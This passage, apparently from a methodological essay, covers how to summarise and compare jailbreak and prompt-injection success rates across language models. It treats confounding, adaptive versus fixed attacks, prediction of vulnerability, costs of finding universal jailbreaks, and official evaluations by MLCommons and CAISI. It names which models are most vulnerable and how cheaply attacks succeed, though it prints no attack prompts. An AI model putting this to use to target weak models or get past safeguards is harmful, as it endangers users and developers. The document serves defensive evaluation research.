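If two predictors in a regression have a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of their estimated effects are 2.3 times as large as they would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. Researchers would need more than five times as many models to regain the lost precision. Adding hosting to the regression made Pal's estimate of the effect of size less precise by about this much.

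A property that researchers can't measure is a worse problem. Suppose size has no effect, one extra unit of safety training lowers the log-odds of a successful attack by 1, and models that are ten times larger usually receive one extra unit. A regression on size alone would give a slope of -1 per tenfold increase in size. Testing more models would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

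Developers disclose little that would help explain why attack success differs between models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average was 41. Six companies, including Amazon, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, received no points for basic model information such as size and design. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that companies were most secretive about the data and computing power used in training. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't guarantee openness about how it was made. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta publish parameters, and attack studies rely heavily on their models, but all three companies scored in the bottom half.

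Leaving out models with missing information can also bias the results. A regression on size has to omit most of the leading closed models, and Pal's had to omit two Gemini models that were among the safest of the twelve.

California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such summaries still conceal the practices, standards and reasons behind the data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) offers a way to estimate the makeup of a model's undisclosed pretraining data. Each model wrote 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, and the researchers sorted the texts by type. For models with known data, the share of web text in the output correlated at 0.92 with the share in the training data. The method doesn't cover safety training, which would still be missing from the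 regression.

Two models may match on every recorded property and still differ greatly in safety. The attack success rate tripled between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* points out that neither the version number nor capability scores would have revealed the change. A careful study can compare models within a family and describe its coefficients as associations, but it still can't adjust for differences known only to the developer.

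### What population do the models represent?

A prediction interval is meant to cover the true success rate of another model from the same population as those tested. For language models, it is hard to say what that population is. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) explain that classical theory treats the true effects as independent draws from an imaginary, infinite population of similar effects. They reject the idea that the studies are a random sample, because researchers design each study in light of earlier ones. Similarly, developers train new models in response to attacks on old ones.

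Researchers could define a real population of models and sample from it. Kim and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with more than 2,000 models, and a random sample from it would justify an interval for the rest of the list. However, such lists contain many modified copies of a few base models and leave out many closed models. Most studies instead use a convenience population, the models the researchers could easily access at the time, so their intervals apply at best to other models that were just as easy to access.

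Higgins and colleagues prefer a Bayesian answer that does not require sampling. The true rates are exchangeable if, before seeing any results, the researchers have no reason to expect one model to be more vulnerable than another. The rates' joint probability distribution *p*(θ₁, …, θₖ) then stays the same when the models are reordered. A researcher who expects a model with half a billion parameters to be more vulnerable than Gemini-2.5-Pro cannot treat the twelve models in the section on chance as exchangeable. That researcher might still accept partial exchangeability, in which the differences that remain after accounting for size are exchangeable. The interval would then be a prediction for a new model of a particular size, but it would not apply to one whose developer had trained it on the test prompts.

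The Cochrane handbook considers a prediction interval more useful as a summary of the spread among the included studies than as a forecast for a new one. On this reading, which is the most cautious one, the range from 3% to 88% describes the twelve models tested and does not predict the result for a thirteenth.

Describing the tested models is enough to show that an average hides large differences, but a buyer who wants to know about an untested model has to assume that it is comparable to the tested ones, which is some form of exchangeability. Researchers can check that assumption by fitting the regression to models released before a certain date and counting how many later models fall inside their 95% prediction intervals. If far fewer than 95% do, the older models are a poor guide to the newer ones.

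### Attackers who adapt

Most comparisons send every model the same prompts, but a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works on a particular target. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using versions of Qwen3.6-27B that differed only in their training against prompt injection. The fixed test used the same six kinds of attack on every version. For the adaptive test, the researchers trained a separate attacking model against each version and gave it ten attempts per task.

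| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence | 28.9% | 94.0% |

Under fixed attacks, the earlier defence lowers the success rate by about 70 percentage points, or 6.0 in log-odds. Under adaptive attacks, it lowers the rate by 4 points, or 1.1 in log-odds. In a meta-regression based on the fixed attacks, the defence would appear to be a strong moderator, even though it makes little practical difference against an attacker who adapts.

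The extra attempts may be part of the reason. Ten independent attempts with a 28.9% chance each would succeed at least once 97% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing between them. But another version, trained with Peng and colleagues' method, held the adaptive attacker's success rate to 9.0% with the same number of attempts. On a separate fixed test of agents that use tools, the two defences performed almost equally well, with attack success rates of 5.5% for the earlier one and 4.7% for the new one.

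Adaptive attacks can also reverse a ranking of defences. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two defences, ACT and BCT. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT protected better against fixed attacks, but when the attacker was trained on the defended model, attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time with BCT and 37.0% with ACT.

Release date is a moderator that could easily mislead in this way. The red-team study of Claude models found that attacks now rarely work if they only encode a request, split it or wrap it in a template, apparently because modern safety training covers them. A comparison based on such prompts would make newer models look much safer than older ones, but it would give little evidence of how well they resist attacks that change in response to the model's answers.

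Researchers can keep the attacker's method and budget the same for every model and let the prompts vary. The attack success rate then estimates how often an attacker with those resources succeeds, but the comparison is no longer fully crossed because the models don't all get the same prompts. Reporting results from both fixed prompts and adaptive attacks would show which moderators matter for both.

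### Changing one property at a time

Matched experiments give much stronger evidence of causes than comparisons of published models. Chang and colleagues ran matched experiments on pretraining data, and Peng and colleagues ran them on defensive training. Peng and colleagues compared three defences that used the same base model and the same 19,000 training examples, so differences in data can't explain the results. Adaptive attacks succeeded 94.0% of the time against the defence that used direct preference optimization, 61.2% against the one that gave each answer a single score, and 9.0% against the one that judged every word separately.

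These experiments are limited because outside researchers can't retrain the leading closed models, and an effect on one base model may not appear on another. The comparison of ACT and BCT covered five models. Under adaptive attacks, ACT gave better protection on four of them, BCT did on Phi-4-reasoning, and neither worked well on a small Gemma model.

Repeating a matched experiment on many base models would combine the strengths of experiments and meta-analysis. For each base model, researchers would calculate the log-odds of attack success with the change minus the log-odds without it. A random-effects analysis of these differences would estimate the average effect and how much it varies between base models. A prediction interval would show whether the same training is likely to help another base model. With ten or more unrelated base models, researchers could also look for factors that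 make the effect larger or smaller. Because training runs differ at random, several per base model would be better than one.

### Prediction without causes

A buyer can use a prediction of how vulnerable a model is without knowing why it is vulnerable. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) predict a model's attack success rate from how similar its responses are to those of models already tested. They collected 82 models from 24 providers and used 79 of the models for prediction. The full test has 2,622 prompts, including some harmless ones for comparison.

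The method starts by sending a few of these prompts, called probes, to every model. A separate program turns each response into a list of numbers, or vector, so that responses with similar content have similar vectors. If models A and B give the vectors *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ in response to probe *j*, the distance between the models over *m* probes is

√(Σ‖*a*ⱼ - *b*ⱼ‖²/*m*).

A standard technique then places the models on an eight-dimensional map, keeping these distances as accurate as possible. The new model's position and the other models' known success rates give a prediction, which Helm and colleagues combine with the success rate they observe on the probes.

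They repeated the exercise 200 times, each time learning from 50 randomly chosen models and predicting the other 29. One aim was to identify the most vulnerable quarter of models. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method finds these models with few false alarms. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.25. The combined method scored 0.84 with ten probes and 0.94 with 50, about 2% of the full test.

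Much of that accuracy comes from testing the new model directly. The observed success rate has 17% of the weight in the combined prediction after one probe and 84% after 50. The table shows how much the similarity between models adds, as measured by a judge that looks for refusal phrases.

| Probes | Reduction in average error compared with the observed rate alone |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points |
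| 50 | 0.3 points |

Similarity is therefore most useful when researchers can run only a few probes. With five probes, the combined method also had a lower error than predicting the average of all the known models or the average of those from the same provider. Item response theory was a stronger baseline and did better than the similarity method alone with ten or more probes. Adding similarity to it reduced the average error at five probes from 12.5 points to 10.8.

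Even responses to harmless prompts contain information about safety, and predictions from them were about as accurate as those from a typical harmful category. Similarity between models also helped in choosing a defence. An example of a refusal that worked well on the most similar model reduced attack success by 32.7 points on average, compared with 28.6 points for an example chosen for a model from the same provider. With a language model as judge, the gap was much smaller, at 22.1 points against 21.2.

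Relationships between models reduce the effective sample size, but they help with prediction because a new model's relatives are good predictors of its behaviour. They also make a random split an easier test than many real cases, since the method has usually learned from some models by the same provider. Holding out whole providers, or all the newest models, would better test how well the method works for an unfamiliar model.

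The predictions are also specific to the judge and the attacks. The average success rate was 51% when Helm and colleagues looked for refusal phrases and 23% when the language model judged the responses, although the two judges ranked the models similarly. The attacks were fixed single messages, so a low predicted rate doesn't mean a model would resist an adaptive attacker.

A prediction may need to specify a model's configuration as well as its name. Helm and colleagues gave one small Gemma model 100 different sets of standing instructions, and the success rate of attacks against it ranged from 22% to 80%. With 50 probes, their method identified the most vulnerable quarter of these configurations with a score of 0.86. A company could use such predictions to decide which configurations to test first with adaptive attacks.

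## When is an average the right number, and what belongs beside it?

The right summary of attack success rates depends on the decision it informs. Earlier sections showed that averages can mislead, but an average is also the most stable number in a results table, and it is the right one for some decisions.

### What averages do well

An average over many models varies less by chance than the individual models' rates. The twelve models in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* have an average attack success rate of 36.5%. If each model answered another 400 prompts, drawn separately for each, the rate for a model near 50% would typically move by 2.5 percentage points and the average by only 0.6. A 2-point rise in the average would therefore suggest a real change, while a single model near 50% would have to rise by about 7 points to suggest one. The average varies more if all the models receive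 the same prompts, as explained earlier.

Averages are useful for comparisons over time, such as checking whether this year's attacks work better than last year's on the same models with the same judge. Official evaluators also use aggregates to track what AI models can do. In April 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI combined many benchmarks into one score, using a form of item response theory and weighting five domains equally. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, with a 95% margin of ±28, which put it about eight months behind the leading US models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, the lag appeared to be about two months.

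CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it published the weights and individual benchmark scores beside the overall score. That score averages over tasks instead of models, so each model has its own score. Researchers could summarise each model's resistance to a fixed list of attacks in the same way.

### Matching the summary to the decision

The same twelve success rates give very different answers to different people:

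| Who needs the number | Suitable summary | Value |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker free to choose the model | Maximum | 70.8% |
| A buyer choosing one of the twelve | That model's own rate | 9.4% for the lowest |
| Someone estimating harm across all users | Mean weighted by use | About 14% in the example below |
| An attacker who meets each model equally often | Plain mean | 36.5% |
| A buyer considering a comparable, untested model | Prediction interval | 3% to 88% |

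Qwen2.5-0.5B has the maximum attack success rate, and an attacker who tried every prompt on all twelve models would succeed at least as often. But a model with half a billion parameters seldom contains enough knowledge to help with a serious crime, so the maximum should cover only models capable enough for the attacker's purpose. If those were DeepSeek-V3 and the two Gemini models, the maximum would be 13.4%.

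*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, argues that a group of capable models should be judged by its weakest member. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its automated toolkit would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyber attacks. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every domain cost $58, and finding one for cyber attacks alone cost $24. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. If those two are counted at $14,000 each, the average for the four models is about $7,000, roughly 120 times the $58 an attacker would spend by choosing Grok.

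Buyers need the rate for the model they intend to use. In the prompt injection competition described earlier, participants breached all 13 models at least once, so only the success rates could distinguish them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help users choose a model. However, the model with the lowest rate in a table is not always clearly the most resistant to attack. Gemini-2.5-Pro's 9.4% and DeepSeek-V3's 12.0% differ by only about 1.2 standard errors if the samples are independent, so a buyer could reasonably choose between them on price.

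An estimate of total harm needs weights. If *w*ᵢ is the share of attacks that reach model *i* and *p*ᵢ is its success rate, the overall rate is

Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

Suppose the two Gemini models each receive 45% of the attacks and the other ten models split the remaining 10% equally. The average attack success rate is 11.4% for the Gemini models and 41.5% for the others, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 11.4% + 0.1 × 41.5%, or about 14%. If the Gemini models together received half of all attacks, the overall rate would be about 26%.

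Weighting the average by how much people use each model is reasonable for indirect prompt injection, because planted text reaches whichever model the victim uses. It works poorly for jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user and can switch to a weaker model, which pushes the overall success rate towards that of the most vulnerable model.

Successful attacks also differ in the harm they do. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an early test in which attacks on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 57% of the time on average across five attacker goals. With 25 attempts at each goal, the average rose to 80%. The goals ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI calls the average useful but recommends examining each goal separately, because a rare success can matter more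 than a common one.

### How MLCommons reports its results

The October 2026 edition of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark reports each rate of unsafe responses under attack beside a baseline, the rate for plain requests. It uses 264 harmful prompts, 24 in each of eleven categories. Across its eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack.

Under attack, all eleven categories of harm have similar unsafe-response rates, between about 15% and 23%, but comparing these rates with their baselines shows that the attacks affected some categories much more than others. The rate for violent crimes rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, which means the attacks defeated a strong safeguard. The attacks made little difference for sexual content, where the rate fell slightly from 20.31% to 17.67%.

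These category figures are averages over the eight models, which makes sense statistically because a single model answers only 24 plain prompts per category. Even if none of its answers is unsafe, its true rate of unsafe answers could be as high as about 14%. The eight models together give 192 answers, and the 1.56% for violent crimes matches three unsafe ones. Pooling makes the category results usable, but it can't show which models gave the unsafe answers.

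MLCommons also chose its models by a published rule, which few attack studies do. It ranked openly available models by downloads over the previous month and took the most popular ones in two size classes, with at most one per developer in each class. The average therefore describes popular open models, but it weights them equally rather than by use, and it leaves out closed models.

The judge is the benchmark's main weakness. On a set of responses labelled by people, it judged 16.4% of the unsafe ones safe and 37.9% of the safe ones unsafe. At those error rates, it would flag 37.9% of the benchmark's responses if all of them were safe, and more if some were unsafe. It flagged only 18.65%, so the correction formula from the section on measurement gives an impossible rate of -42%. The error rates from the labelled set therefore don't apply to the benchmark's responses, and the true rates remain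 unknown.

Maple and colleagues rely partly on relative grades to deal with this. They divide each model's unsafe-response rate by a reference model's. For example, a ratio of 0.5 or less is graded "Very Good", and a ratio of 3 or more is graded "Poor". The top grade, "Excellent", instead requires an unsafe-response rate of at most 0.1%. The ratio stays the same if the judge misses the same share of unsafe responses from every model, but false positives change it. Suppose the true rates are 5% for the reference model and 15% for another model, a ratio of 3. A judge that catches every unsafe response but also flags 10% of safe ones would measure 14.5% and 23.5%. The ratio would fall to 1.6, and the second model's grade would improve from "Poor" to "Fair".

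### How governments compare models

The best-known official comparison gives a single figure for the US models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for "U.S. reference models". CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four US ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4.

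Pooling barely affects that comparison. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives a range of 5% to 12% for the US models, and even 12% is far below 94%. A buyer choosing between the US models would still want the separate rates, since 12% is more than twice 5%.

NIST says that agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than US "frontier" models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. This result is harder to interpret because a ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, which are very different risks for someone deploying the agent.

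The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed the danger of relying on foreign AI. Three models from one company can't support a conclusion that broad. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a model from another Chinese company, and none of 31 public attacks hijacked an agent based on it. When an automated system developed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as the closed US models.

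The 2026 assessment is also better suited to explaining differences, because it gives each model its own rate with a standard error. For each model, CAISI found the public attack that worked best on one set of scenarios, then measured its success rate on another. This comes closer to what a real attacker would do than sending every model the same attack, and using a second set keeps lucky results on the first from inflating the rate. But the closed US models ran with their developers' extra safeguards, while the open models ran without any. The results compare products as people would use them, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the models' training.

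### Reporting the whole range of attack settings

In their May 2026 paper against reporting only an attack's best setting, Maple and colleagues propose two measures to publish beside the best rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best setting stands above the average one:

VSM = (best ASR - mean ASR)/best ASR.

It is 0 if all settings work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of harmful requests that succeed under at least one setting. The table gives both measures for the 36 settings of the encoding attack described earlier.

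| Target model | Best setting | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 0.84 | 43% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 0.80 | 100% |

The best attack setting against Llama succeeds on 17 of 100 requests, but 43 succeed under at least one setting. A developer who trained the model only against the best setting could leave it vulnerable to the other 26. A second attack, in which another model keeps rewording the request, varied less between its settings, with a VSM of 0.43 on Mistral and 0.31 on Qwen.

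Some researchers would say the best success rate is the right one to report, since an attacker will use whatever works best. Maple and colleagues agree that it is a valid measure of the strongest single setting, and they want to keep it and report more alongside it. They also argue that this takes little extra work, because researchers who report a best setting have usually tried several.

VSM depends on which settings the researchers include. If they added 36 settings that never worked, Mistral's VSM would rise from 0.80 to 0.90, although the attack would be as dangerous as before. Union Coverage rises with the number of attempts, even if the settings don't matter. If every request had an 81% chance of success on each attempt, two attempts with the best setting would cover 96% of requests. To show that different settings work on different requests, researchers should compare the coverage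 of 36 settings with that of 36 attempts with the best setting.

The same measures can describe a set of models. For the twelve models, the equivalent of VSM is (70.8 - 36.5)/70.8, or 0.48. Union Coverage would be the share of prompts that succeed on at least one model, which is what an attacker with access to all twelve could achieve. Calculating it requires each prompt's result on each model, which published tables rarely include.

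### What a study of several models should publish

A reader can choose a suitable summary, or look for the causes of the differences, only if the study provides enough detail. The most useful items are:

- The number of attempts and successes for each model and attack, with the same figures for plain requests. Readers can then apply their own weights.
- An exact definition of success, including the number of attempts per request and the treatment of empty or blocked replies. MLCommons could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because some studies count any reply that isn't a refusal and others require an answer that achieves the harmful goal.
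- Tau on the log-odds scale, with a confidence interval.
- A prediction interval, with an explanation of how the researchers chose the models.
- The size of the interaction between models and attacks, which shows whether the ranking would change with a different attack.
- The judge's false positive and false negative rates for each model.
- The raw responses, or at least the outcome of each prompt on each model.

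Pal's study shows why the judge's errors should be reported separately for each model. One person checked about 80 responses per model, and the study measured that person's agreement with the judge using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.91 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, the safest model, but only 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the most vulnerable. Kappa doesn't show whether the judge counted too many successes or too few, so the rates of false positives and false negatives would be more useful. Pal also recommends recording each model's version and the test date, because companies change and retire hosted models.

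Most of this takes little extra work, because researchers already have the counts and can calculate tau and the prediction interval from them in minutes. Measuring interactions takes more work, since every attack has to run on every model. With twelve models, twelve attacks and 100 requests, that means 14,400 responses. Human labels are probably the largest expense, because even 100 per model would mean 1,200 labels and still leave wide margins of error. A team could cover some of that expense by sending fewer prompts, since 400 per model is more than it needs to measure differences as large as those between the twelve models.

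The more serious objection is that detailed tables can direct attackers to the weakest models. Pal acknowledges this risk but thinks the benefit to people choosing a model outweighs it. Pal's argument is strong for overall success rates, because FAR.AI's low prices suggest that an attacker can find a weak model cheaply, while many buyers have neither the skills nor the time to run such tests. Publishing the rates also pressures developers to fix the problem.

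It is weaker for detailed results about the most dangerous requests, especially with open models, whose developers can't recall the copies people have downloaded. MLCommons left the models' names out of its 2025 draft results, but its 2026 edition names all eight and gives each an overall grade. It still withholds each model's results by category, partly because it can't yet give reliable margins of error. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average over all the models. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help the organisations that respond to it, and MLCommons expects to publish them once it can report margins of error.

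Researchers can release much of the data without the dangerous text. A table with a code number for each prompt and a 1 or 0 for each model's response is enough to fit the mixed-effects models described earlier and to calculate Union Coverage. Leaving out each prompt's category would also make it harder for an attacker to learn which model is weakest on a topic. Checking the judge still requires the responses, which MLCommons keeps for authorised auditors and researchers.
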